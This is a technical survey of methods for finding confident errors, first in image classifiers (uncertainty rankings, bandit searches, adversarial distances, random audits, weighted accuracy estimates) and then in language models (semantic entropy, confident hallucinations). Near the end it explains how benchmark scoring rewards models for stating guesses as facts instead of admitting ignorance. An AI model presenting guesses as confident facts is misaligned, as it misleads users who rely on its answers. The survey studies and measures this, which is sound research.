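Some methods choose inputs as a set, because the most uncertain inputs may all reveal the same weakness. ATS selects inputs whose outputs suggest different patterns of failure. DeepGD, by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, runs a genetic search for sets of inputs that have both high Gini impurity and very different features. SETS also combines uncertainty with diversity, but saves time by first reducing the test set to its most uncertain inputs.

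SETS can't find confident errors because its first step discards them before selecting for diversity. DeepGD could select one for its unusual features, but its search still has to trade diversity off against uncertainty, and diversity gives no reason to expect that a particular confident prediction is wrong. Selecting varied inputs finds confident errors mainly because some labels go to inputs that an uncertainty ranking would skip.

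Selecting for diversity can also reduce the number of faults found. In the same tests as NCIP, SETS scored 0.367 on the first 500 inputs for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.541 for DeepGini. ATS had a lower APFD than DeepGini on all six unaltered test sets in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. Such methods can still be useful, because a developer may learn more from 100 faults of many kinds than from 150 copies of the same one. However, they solve a different problem from finding hidden faults.

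RTS addresses the opposite problem, which is labeling inputs that are uncertain only because they are noisy. It tries to filter these out before ranking the rest. On corrupted Fashion-MNIST images, RTS had the highest APFD of any method at 58.9%, compared with 55.9% for DuFP and 54.8% for DeepGini. On the ordinary images, RTS scored 77.6%, below DeepGini's 83.7%. Filtering can leave more labels for other inputs, but it may also discard a valid input because it is unusual, whereas DuFP treats being unusual as a reason to label an input.

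### Disagreement between separately trained models

Checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Networks that start from different random weights are more independent. If the tested network classifies an image as a 4 and a second network classifies it as a 9, at least one of them is wrong, even if both are confident.

When two networks disagree on a two-class problem, exactly one of them is wrong. If they are equally accurate overall, each is wrong in half of their disagreements, because the mistakes they share add equally to both totals. A tester who labels only confident disagreements could therefore expect to find a fault with about every second label. Among confident predictions in general, finding one might take 50 labels or more. With more than two classes, both networks can be wrong, so the tester may find faults even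 more often.

Disagreement between networks cannot reveal the mistakes they share. If a second network repeats 70% of the tested network's confident errors, disagreement can reveal at most the other 30%. Networks that learned from the same pictures of black dogs and white cats will probably all classify a white dog as a cat. Adding more networks would hardly help unless they had learned from different data. Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks gave the same answer on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, including any that all eight misclassified in the same way.

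### An error that looks like a correct prediction

The methods all fail on errors where the network is consistently confident and the input's features lie deep inside the wrong class. Suppose the network assigns a badly written 9 a probability of 0.99 of being a 4 at every checkpoint, and the image's features are at a distance of 0.10 from the training 4s and 1.00 from the nearest other class.

The misclassified 9 has the values in the last row of each worked example. NCIP gives it low variation and a large margin, for a score of −0.9. DuFP gives it low ambiguity and low atypicality, for a score of 0. A real 4 can have exactly the same values, so both methods rank the 9 among thousands of ordinary 4s at the bottom of the list.

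Combining the two methods would not help, because they give the same result. DSA gives the image a low score for the same reason as DuFP, and SETS discards it. PRIMA's mutants would probably all classify the image as a 4, since a small change would not move it out of that class.

Nearest neighbour smoothing and TestRank might catch a confident misclassification, but only if they use features from a separate image model. Suppose the tested network confidently classifies a 9 as a 4. If the separate model places the image among the 9s, smoothing will average the prediction of 4 with ten confident predictions of 9, and the image will move to the top of the ranking. If a person would hesitate over the image, the separate model may well place it among the 4s instead. Both methods are more likely to catch a clear photograph that the tested network misclassified because of a gap in its training data,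 provided that the separate model doesn't have the same gap.

The published results don't show how common confident errors are. Li and colleagues, Bao and colleagues, and the two 2026 papers on DuFP and NCIP all give confident errors as a reason for their methods, but they report results over all faults together, without counting how many confident errors each method found. Their gains could come largely from better ranking of inputs the model was already fairly uncertain about. Hu and colleagues generated confident errors and counted how many each method found. None of TestRank, DSA, PRIMA and ATS reliably beat random selection at finding them.

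The limit on output scores applies to these methods in a weaker form. If $e(x)$ stands for everything a method measures about an input, the best it can do is to rank by

$$P(\text{the prediction is wrong} \mid e(x))$$

Evidence beyond the model's output divides the inputs into finer groups, some of which have high error rates even though the network is confident. The order within each group is arbitrary. If 2 in every 1,000 inputs that look like typical 4s are really something else, a tester must label an average of 500 inputs to find each one, unless further evidence distinguishes them.

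## Finding confident errors by search and by random sampling

The rankings in the previous section fix the order of the inputs before labelling starts, whereas a search uses the labels collected so far to choose which inputs to label next. For example, if a confident prediction turns out to be wrong, the tester can label similar inputs. Random sampling of the confident inputs usually finds fewer errors than a good search, but it lets the tester estimate how many of those inputs are misclassified.

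Search and random sampling both use labels that could have gone to uncertain inputs, where faults are more common. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, labeling an input from the uncertain group reveals a fault 30% of the time. Labeling a random input from the confident group reveals one 2% of the time if the network is overconfident and 0.5% if it is calibrated.

### Paying people to look for errors

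Attenberg and colleagues designed Beat the Machine, a game that pays people to find web pages that a classifier gets wrong. In the first version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, earned 1 cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that trusted judges confirmed as an error. The judges took between a few minutes and a few hours, so the workers couldn't tell whether their approach was working.

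Attenberg and colleagues then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately. But workers mostly submitted harmless pages the classifier had flagged as hate speech, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid in proportion to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents only for a mistake the classifier made with nearly 100% confidence.

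The experiment used two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. For comparison, student interns checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each part of the confidence range. On adult content, more than 25% of the game's submissions were errors, compared with 16% of the sampled pages. On hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. A quarter of the errors from the game were objectionable pages that a classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence.

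These percentages don't show which method takes less work. A worker could look at many pages and submit only the promising ones, while the sample counts every page that the students checked. The game also can't show how common an error is, because workers search the whole web for errors. It does seem to find different kinds of errors than random sampling does. Attenberg and colleagues trained one model on the cases from the game and another on the sampled cases, and each model did poorly on the other's cases.

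The game only works if ordinary people can think of difficult inputs and find examples of them. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that makes this easier. It learns readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and workers then challenge those rules. For the cat and dog classifier, a rule might be "white animals are cats", and most people could quickly think of a white dog.

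### Searching one group at a time

The algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues chooses the inputs itself and asks people only for labels. It doesn't need the model's training data or internals. It works as follows:

1. Collect the test inputs that the model assigns to a class of interest, such as "cat", with a confidence above 0.65.
2. Find simple patterns in the recorded features, such as "white fur and no whiskers", and use them to divide the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
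3. Label one random input from each group.
4. Give each group a score that combines the average reward from its labels so far with a bonus for having few labels.
5. Label a random input from the group with the highest score, update the scores, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Steps 3 to 5 are a multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. The reward is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, minus 0.2 times the cost of the label. If group $i$ has an average reward of $\bar{u}_i$ from $n_i$ labels, and all the groups together have $n$ labels, the score is

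$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Suppose labellers have found 4 errors among 10 inputs in group A and none among 2 inputs in group B. Ignoring labelling costs, A scores $0.4 + 0.70 = 1.10$ and B scores $0 + 1.58 = 1.58$, so the algorithm picks the next input from B. If three more inputs from B reveal no errors, B's score falls to 1.04 while A's rises to 1.14, and the algorithm returns to A.

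Labeling an input also removes it from its group, which makes earlier results less informative about the inputs that remain. The algorithm therefore multiplies each past result by the number of inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left when that result was recorded. For example, if 40 inputs remained then and 20 remain now, the result is multiplied by one half.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the algorithm on two collections of sentences about films, on Amazon reviews and on photographs of cats and dogs, labelling up to 20% of the confident inputs. The entropy of the errors across the groups, which measures how widely they were spread, was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. On the photographs, the search collected more reward than choosing inputs at random, choosing the least confident ones or choosing those furthest from the training data. It often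 chose white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and chose fewer white cats, which were included in it.

The search does better than choosing a group at random only if errors are more common in some groups than in others. It had an advantage on three of the four data sets, because Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the errors by removing whole subgroups from the training data. The Amazon data are a more natural test, in which a model trained on electronics reviews classified book reviews. The tester also needs many more labels than there are groups, since with 200 groups and 100 labels the search would never get past step 3.

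### Rewarding varied errors

A bandit algorithm that finds a productive group keeps returning to it. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, show what this can lead to. On photographs of cats and dogs, the first five errors from an ideal bandit policy were mostly tabby cats near a cage. Their alternative measures how well the errors found so far, $S$, cover the whole set of confident inputs:

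$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(x, s)$$

Here $c_x$ is the model's confidence in its prediction for $x$, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between two inputs grows. An error of a new kind adds much more to $U$ than another tabby near a cage, which adds almost nothing. The search estimates the error rate in each group of similar inputs and labels the input with the highest expected gain.

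This search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit algorithm on the four data sets. This is unsurprising, since Lakkaraju and colleagues hadn't designed the bandit to maximize coverage. Bansal and Weld also report that the search achieved more coverage than labelling the least confident inputs above the threshold.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found that labelling the least confident inputs gave more coverage than Bansal and Weld's search on all four of the same data sets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each data set and allowed each search 100 labels. They explain that an error adds more to coverage when it is near confident predictions, even if the model wasn't confident about the error itself. A tester can therefore get high coverage by finding many easy errors. This doesn't explain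 why Bansal and Weld got the opposite result. Their test sets were up to five times as large, which may be part of the reason.

### Errors found and errors expected

Maurer and Bennette also object to counting every error above 0.65 as a discovery. A calibrated two-class model is wrong on 35% of its predictions at that confidence, so a search that finds errors there may reveal nothing unexpected. They propose the standardized discovery ratio, or SDR, which divides the number of errors found by the number that the model's confidence implies. For a set $Q$ of labelled inputs,

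$$SDR = \frac{\text{errors found in } Q}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)}$$

In the example with 10,000 inputs, labelling the whole uncertain group reveals 300 faults, the same number expected from the network's confidence, so the SDR is 1. In the overconfident version, labelling 300 random inputs from the confident group reveals 6 faults on average, compared with an expected 1.5, so the SDR is 4. The ratio shows where the network's confidence is misleading, but it is the wrong measure for a tester who only wants to find many faults. It is also unstable at high confidence, where few errors are expected. With 1.5 expected errors, a single wrong reference label can change the SDR by 0.67.

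Maurer and Bennette's own search takes its name from the problem of deciding where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. For $n$ inputs, it tries to maximize

$$W = \sum_{s \in S} \ln \frac{1}{1 - c_s} - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \min_{s \in S} d(x, s)$$

The first sum scores each error by the model's confidence in it, giving 1.2 for an error at 0.70 confidence and 4.6 for one at 0.99. The rest of the formula subtracts the average distance from an input to the nearest known error, so errors in unexplored areas add more to the total. A logistic regression, refitted after every label, estimates the probability that each input is an error.

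The reward alone doesn't direct the search to confident inputs. For a calibrated model, the expected reward is $0.30 \times 1.2 = 0.36$ at a confidence of 0.70 and only $0.01 \times 4.6 = 0.05$ at 0.99. Ignoring the distances, the search selects the input at 0.99 over the one at 0.70 only if the error rate for similar inputs, estimated from the labels so far, is at least 8%. To find confident errors, the search therefore needs some early evidence of overconfidence and features that the regression can use to predict where else it occurs.

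The results fit this. On the two sentence collections, where the models were most overconfident at fairly low confidence, all four searches had similar SDRs. On the book reviews and the photographs, where overconfidence was greater at high confidence, Maurer and Bennette's search usually had the highest SDR. Its median SDR on the photographs was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of either the bandit algorithm or labelling the inputs the model was least confident about.

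### Predictions that are unusually easy to change

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, look for images on which a prediction is less stable than its confidence suggests. They use the Boundary Attack, which starts with a heavily altered image that the model classifies differently. In many small random steps, the attack makes this image as similar to the original as it can without restoring the original prediction. If $x'$ is the final image, the adversarial distance is

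$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \text{MAE}(x, x') - F(c_x)$$

MAE is the average difference between the pixels of the two images, and $F(c_x)$ is the typical difference for predictions with the same confidence. If predictions with 0.95 confidence typically change after an average alteration of 0.010 per pixel, an image whose prediction changes after 0.004 has an adversarial distance of −0.006. The tester labels the images with the lowest distances first. The method compares each image with others at the same confidence, so it doesn't simply select the least confident ones.

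Bennette and colleagues created confident errors in three ways. They removed black cats from one model's training photographs, tested a model trained on colour images with grey images of faces, and trained a footwear classifier for too long. They applied temperature scaling to each model so that the errors found wouldn't merely reflect poor calibration. Each of 1,000 runs used 2,000 images with confidence above 0.65 and a budget of 50 labels.

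On the cat and dog photographs, the search found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 labels and at more than twice the expected rate after 50. Random sampling, the two earlier searches, and labelling the images the model was least confident about all found errors at about the expected rate (an SDR of about 1). When Bennette and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence alone, the model showed very little overconfidence. The search could still find extra errors because a well-calibrated group can contain both unstable predictions that are often wrong and stable ones that are almost always right.

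However, the least confident images contained more errors in total than Lakkaraju and colleagues' search found. This also conflicts with their own finding that the search beat labelling the least confident inputs.

The method can find errors that don't form groups, but they must be unstable, so it would miss a 9 that looks so much like a 4 that only a large alteration changes the prediction. The attack also requires running the model many times on every image, which could be expensive if an outside company charges for each prediction. The SDR fell as the number of labels grew, so the distance mainly helps to choose the first few inputs.

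### What a random audit can prove

A search that finds nothing proves little, because the errors may be somewhere it didn't look. A random audit, which gives every confident input the same chance of selection, supports a conclusion even if it reveals no errors. If a share $p$ of the confident predictions is wrong, the probability that 300 random labels reveal no error is about $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

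$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a tester labels 300 randomly chosen inputs from a group of 9,000 confident ones, and more than about 1% of the group's predictions are wrong, the sample will contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. A tester who finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the group contains at most about 90 faults. The bound after $n$ labels without an error is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% in a large collection would take about 3,000 such labels. If the tester finds one error among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 140 faults.

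An audit of 300 inputs distinguishes the two versions of the example fairly well. It finds an average of 1.5 faults in the calibrated network and 6 in the overconfident one. If the tester treats four or more faults as a sign of overconfidence, the audit wrongly flags the calibrated network about 7% of the time and correctly flags the overconfident one about 85% of the time.

Wrong labels can easily spoil this test. If labellers mislabel 1 input in 200, they will add about 1.5 false faults to the audit, as many as the calibrated network's real ones. The tester should therefore have someone recheck every apparent fault, which takes little work because there are few. The bound applies only to the collection the tester sampled. If users later send different kinds of input, the tester needs a new audit.

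### Correcting an accuracy estimate

The labels that are best for finding faults give misleading estimates of accuracy. In the overconfident example, the network is right on 95.2% of all 10,000 inputs. A tester who labels only the uncertain group would report 70% accuracy from that group alone, or 97% by assuming that every unlabelled prediction is right. The 97% estimate understates the number of errors by more than a third.

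The tester can correct for uneven selection by giving each labelled input a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection, $\pi_i$. If $y_i$ is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{E} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose the tester labels a random 700 of the 1,000 uncertain inputs and a random 300 of the 9,000 confident ones. The selection probabilities are 0.7 and 1/30, so each fault found in the uncertain group stands for about 1.43 faults and each one found in the confident group stands for 30. If the tester finds 210 faults in the uncertain group and 6 in the confident group, the estimated total is $300 + 180 = 480$, which is the true number. This correction can't work if confident inputs have no chance of selection, because the tester then has no labels from that group to weight.

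*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes dividing the data this way as a simple, non-adaptive approach. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose inputs one at a time and use the earlier labels to decide which to choose next. If $q_m$ is the probability with which they chose the $m$-th of $M$ labelled inputs from a test set of size $N$, its weight in their estimate is

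$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m} \left( \frac{1}{(N-m+1)\, q_m} - 1 \right)$$

When every remaining input is equally likely to be chosen, all the weights are 1. When 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are labeled, the first input chosen has a weight of about 0.19 if it was ten times as likely as average to be chosen, and about 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely.

### Using a second model to choose confident errors

Kossen and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when the tester selects inputs in proportion to their expected loss. When estimating accuracy, the expected loss is the probability that the prediction is wrong. Using the network's own confidence to calculate that probability works badly if the network is overconfident.

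Suppose a tester can label 100 inputs and selects them from the overconfident example in proportion to one minus the confidence. About 13 will come from the confident group. Since 2% of that group is misclassified, about 77% of such samples will contain none of its faults, giving an estimate of zero. Each fault found adds about 700 to the estimate. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all are far from the true number.

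Kossen and colleagues use a second model to estimate the probability that the network being tested is wrong. If the network classifies an image of a 9 as a 4 with a confidence of 0.99, but the second model assigns the 4 a probability of only 0.2, the chance of selecting the image for labeling is proportional to 0.8 rather than the 0.01 implied by the network's confidence. Every input also keeps a minimum chance of selection, which limits the size of the weights that correct for uneven sampling.

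Kossen and colleagues tested several second models on an 18-layer network for Fashion-MNIST with only 250 training images. Selecting inputs by the network's own uncertainty gave a less precise estimate of the loss than random sampling. The best second model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They point out that a second model can succeed by making different mistakes from the network and needn't be more accurate. They then used groups of similar networks as the second model for networks with 50,000 training images. This took about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the tested network's uncertainty underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, and the group of networks avoided most of these underestimates.

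If the second model repeats some of the first one's mistakes, a ranking based on disagreement misses them. Active testing still selects one occasionally and gives it a large weight, so a poor second model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Finding failures while estimating accuracy

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) concerns operational testing, which estimates how well a system will perform on the inputs it receives in use. It presents DeepEST, a method designed to estimate accuracy and reveal many faults with a single set of labels. DeepEST chooses the first input at random. For each later choice, it favours suspicious inputs with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks at random. One version treats low confidence as suspicious, and another combines confidence with DSA, the distance from the training data. DeepEST then weights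 the results to correct for the uneven selection.

Each method was run 30 times with 200 labels from a test set of 10,000. The table compares DeepEST with simple random sampling. A precision above 1 means DeepEST's accuracy estimates had a smaller mean squared error.

| Network and data | All faults | Found, random | Found, confidence | Found, combined | Precision, confidence | Precision, combined |
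|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.86 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.81 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.81 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The version that used only confidence found the most faults on every network, but its accuracy estimates were always less precise than those from random sampling. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, its squared error was about seven times as large. This is likely because confident errors were rarely selected but had large weights when they were. The combined version found fewer faults than the confidence-only version, but its estimates were more precise than those from random sampling on three of the five networks. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were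 only 30 runs.

With larger budgets, the confidence version found few new faults on MNIST. Guerriero and colleagues explain that it had already found most of the low-confidence faults and rarely selected the others. With 400 or 800 labels, a version based only on DSA found more faults.

### Dividing 1,000 labels between the two groups

A tester who can label 1,000 inputs can decide how many to take from the confident group. The table shows the average results for the overconfident network, assuming inputs are chosen at random within each group. The last column gives the standard error of the weighted accuracy estimate, which is the typical size of its error.

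| Labels for uncertain inputs | Labels for confident inputs | Faults found | Confident errors among them | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 0 | no valid estimate |
| 900 | 100 | 272 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 700 | 300 | 216 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 500 | 160 | 10 | 0.57 |
| 267 | 733 | 95 | 15 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 900 | 48 | 18 | 0.59 |

The last row divides the labels between the groups in proportion to their size, as a random sample of 1,000 inputs from the whole collection would on average. The standard error for such a sample would be slightly higher, at 0.64 points, because the split would vary by chance. Labelling 733 confident inputs gives the most precise estimate because the confident group is so large that uncertainty about its error rate affects the estimate most.

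By moving 300 labels to the confident group, the tester finds 84 fewer faults than uncertainty-based selection would have found, a drop of 28%, but learns roughly how many faults remain in that group. Six faults in 300 labels mean that the group probably contains between 65 and 390 faults, while the network's confidence implies only 45. The accuracy estimate is almost as precise as one from 1,000 random labels, and the tester finds more than four times as many faults as with random labels. If the network is calibrated, the tester finds about 88 fewer faults than with uncertainty-based selection and sees little sign of a problem in the confident group.

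For most purposes, it seems sensible to do the audit first, since its result shows whether to search the confident group. Suppose the tester finds 6 faults in the audit, and 3 of them are white dogs. If the confident group contains 300 white animals and 90 of them are misclassified dogs, the audit will have covered about 10 of these animals. The tester can label the other 290 and find about 87 more faults, the same rate as among uncertain inputs. If the remaining 410 labels go to uncertain inputs, the total is again about 216 faults, but 93 of them are confident errors instead of 6. If the 6 faults found in the audit have nothing in common, the tester has no reason to expect more than one fault in every 50 further labels in the confident group, and should spend the remaining labels on uncertain inputs.

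## Confident errors in language models

The rankings, searches and audits described so far are for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. To rank questions by uncertainty, a tester has to turn these distributions into a single score for the whole answer. Researchers have several ways to do this, and all of them give low uncertainty to some wrong answers.

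### Uncertainty scores for text

The simplest score uses the token probabilities directly. If the answer to question $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, its average log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A low value suggests that the model was unsure. Some researchers use only the first token of the answer, because it often nearly determines the rest. For example, once a model has written "Miley", "Cyrus" is nearly certain. The gap between the two most likely first tokens corresponds to a classifier's margin.

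Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It is Paris" appears uncertain, although both responses give the same answer.

A tester can also ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. The model then samples each token at random according to its probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). Counting the different answers has the same weakness, because two wordings of one answer count as two. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this:

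1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Use another language model to check whether each answer in a pair implies the other, and group the answers that do.
3. Add up the probability of each group, $p(c)$, and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and the share of answers in a group serves as its probability:

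| Question | Sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Sydney" 6 times, "It is Sydney" 3 times, "Sydney, Australia" once | 0.90 | 0 |
| What is the capital of Turkey? | "Ankara" 7 times, "Istanbul" 3 times | 0.61 | 0.61 |

All ten answers about Australia are wrong (the capital is Canberra), but they agree, so their semantic entropy is zero and the question is a confident error. The question about Turkey is an uncertain correct input because the model's usual answer is right. Entropy over wordings ranks the Australian question first only because the model happened to phrase its answer in three ways. Semantic entropy ignores those differences in wording, so it ranks the error last.

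Agreement between samples also depends on the sampling temperature, which works the same way as in temperature scaling. If a model at a temperature of 1 gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, ten samples all agree on the wrong answer 11% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all ten agree on it 55% of the time.

A small sample can't distinguish between high levels of confidence either. A model sampled ten times will usually give the same answer each time, whether that answer's probability is 0.99 or 0.9999. For image classifiers, differences of this size often determined where an error ranked.

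### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Some confident hallucinations are easy to explain, because the model learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded these and looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer correctly. Their procedure was as follows:

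1. Ask a question after three solved examples, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Keep the question only if the model consistently gives the reference answer.
2. Ask it again after a different introduction and one solved example. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob take a test that Bob only needs to pass.
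3. Keep the cases where the greedy answer is now wrong. Discard synonyms and near matches, which removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors.
4. Measure certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy over ten samples.

The experiments used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. For each measure, an answer counted as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. Using the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold, so more of the errors would have counted as certain.

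Between 10% and 40% of the errors had a certainty above the threshold. With the child's introduction, about 20% of Mistral's errors on TriviaQA had a first-token probability above 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one above 0.9. Certainty in errors was about the same for Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters as for the version with 9 billion, or slightly higher.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Mistral gave 18,916 correct answers and made 691 errors on TriviaQA with the child's introduction. If 20% of the errors were certain, the certain errors made up about 0.7% of all answers. A threshold of 0.5 is a weak standard for certainty, since a calibrated model would be wrong about half the time at that level. The instruction-tuned result is stronger evidence.

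Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Simhi and colleagues print six examples, one of which asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model's answer, Molly Parker, is correct for the 2018 remake. In another, the model answers "species richness", the standard term for the number of different species in an area, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". In a third, Mistral is clearly wrong to name J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, which it did with a probability of 0.99 after earlier answering "Scholastic Inc".

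Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the high-certainty errors were just noise by comparing those made after each of the two introductions. Of the high-certainty errors made after either introduction, 7% to 36% occurred after both, compared with 2% to 13% for randomly chosen errors. However, the least certain errors also recurred more often than expected by chance. When they measured certainty by probability, the overlap was 10% to 29% for the least certain errors and 18% to 36% for the most certain. Certainty therefore explains only part of the repetition, and some questions probably cause errors for other reasons.

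They then tested three measures for deciding which doubtful answers a model should withhold: the first token's probability, the number of different sampled answers, and predictive entropy, which averages the negative log-probability of sampled answers. All three missed a substantial share of the errors on all six models, and counting different answers did worst. This is partly expected, because a method that withholds only uncertain answers can't stop errors the model is certain about. A stricter threshold would stop more errors but also withhold more correct answers.

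### Separating knowledge from certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. In the Australian example, the model may be unable to produce the right answer, or it may answer "Canberra" to a differently worded question. The sampled answers alone don't distinguish these cases, which may need different remedies.

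In the knowledge test, the three base models got all six attempts right on about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and none right on about 30%, with few questions in between. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 32% and 63%.

To check this division, the researchers used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers. They averaged the activations for correct answers, $F$, and for wrong ones, $H$, and shifted the activations $E$ for a new question in the direction of the correct ones:

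$$E' = E + \alpha (F - H)$$

Steering adds no facts, so it should mainly help when the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly in all six attempts, and 5% to 7% on questions it had got wrong every time. This difference supports separating errors by whether the model knows the answer, but about four fifths of the "known" errors remained. The corrections on questions it had always got wrong suggest that six attempts are sometimes too few to show what a model knows.

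*HACK* also shows that models make these errors even without strange introductions. When the prompt simply asked for accurate answers, the base models still got 4% to 12% of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. With prompts written to resemble ordinary requests, the models made 9% to 43% of such errors with certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, Mistral made such errors with certainty on roughly 0.9% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 3.6% in Natural Questions.

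To test remedies, the researchers measured what share of the certain errors each one caught. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer caught the smallest share, and methods based on certainty caught the next smallest. Probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is wrong, caught more. Increasing the share of certain errors in the probe's training data to 65% improved it further, and it beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%. As with fault detection for classifiers, evidence beyond the model's output helped, but the probe requires access to the model's internals and a supply of known errors.

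### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains false answers statistically. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

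Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On those nine, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the answer is right with probability $p$, guessing is worthwhile when

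$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > t$$

A wrong answer loses 9 points when $t = 0.9$ and 3 points when $t = 0.75$, although the paper mistakenly gives the second penalty as 2.

This explains why models state guesses as if they were facts, but a model can word an answer confidently even when its probabilities show uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Each answer looked confident, but semantic entropy would have been high because the answers disagreed, so a tester who ranked questions by semantic entropy would probably have found the error.

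The incentive to guess may also make a model give the same answer each time it is asked a question. Suppose a model has learned that one answer is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours repeating the best guess, which reduces the semantic entropy to zero even though the answer is wrong 40% of the time. This argument goes beyond Kalai and colleagues' proof, which concerns the choice between guessing and not answering.

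There is some evidence that later training has this effect. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a plot from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and less well calibrated afterwards. But poorer calibration need not mean a poorer ranking. *HACK* sets a new threshold for each model, so its figures are more relevant to ranking. They show the share of Mistral's errors that were certain, using the ordinary prompts:

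| Certainty measure | Questions | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
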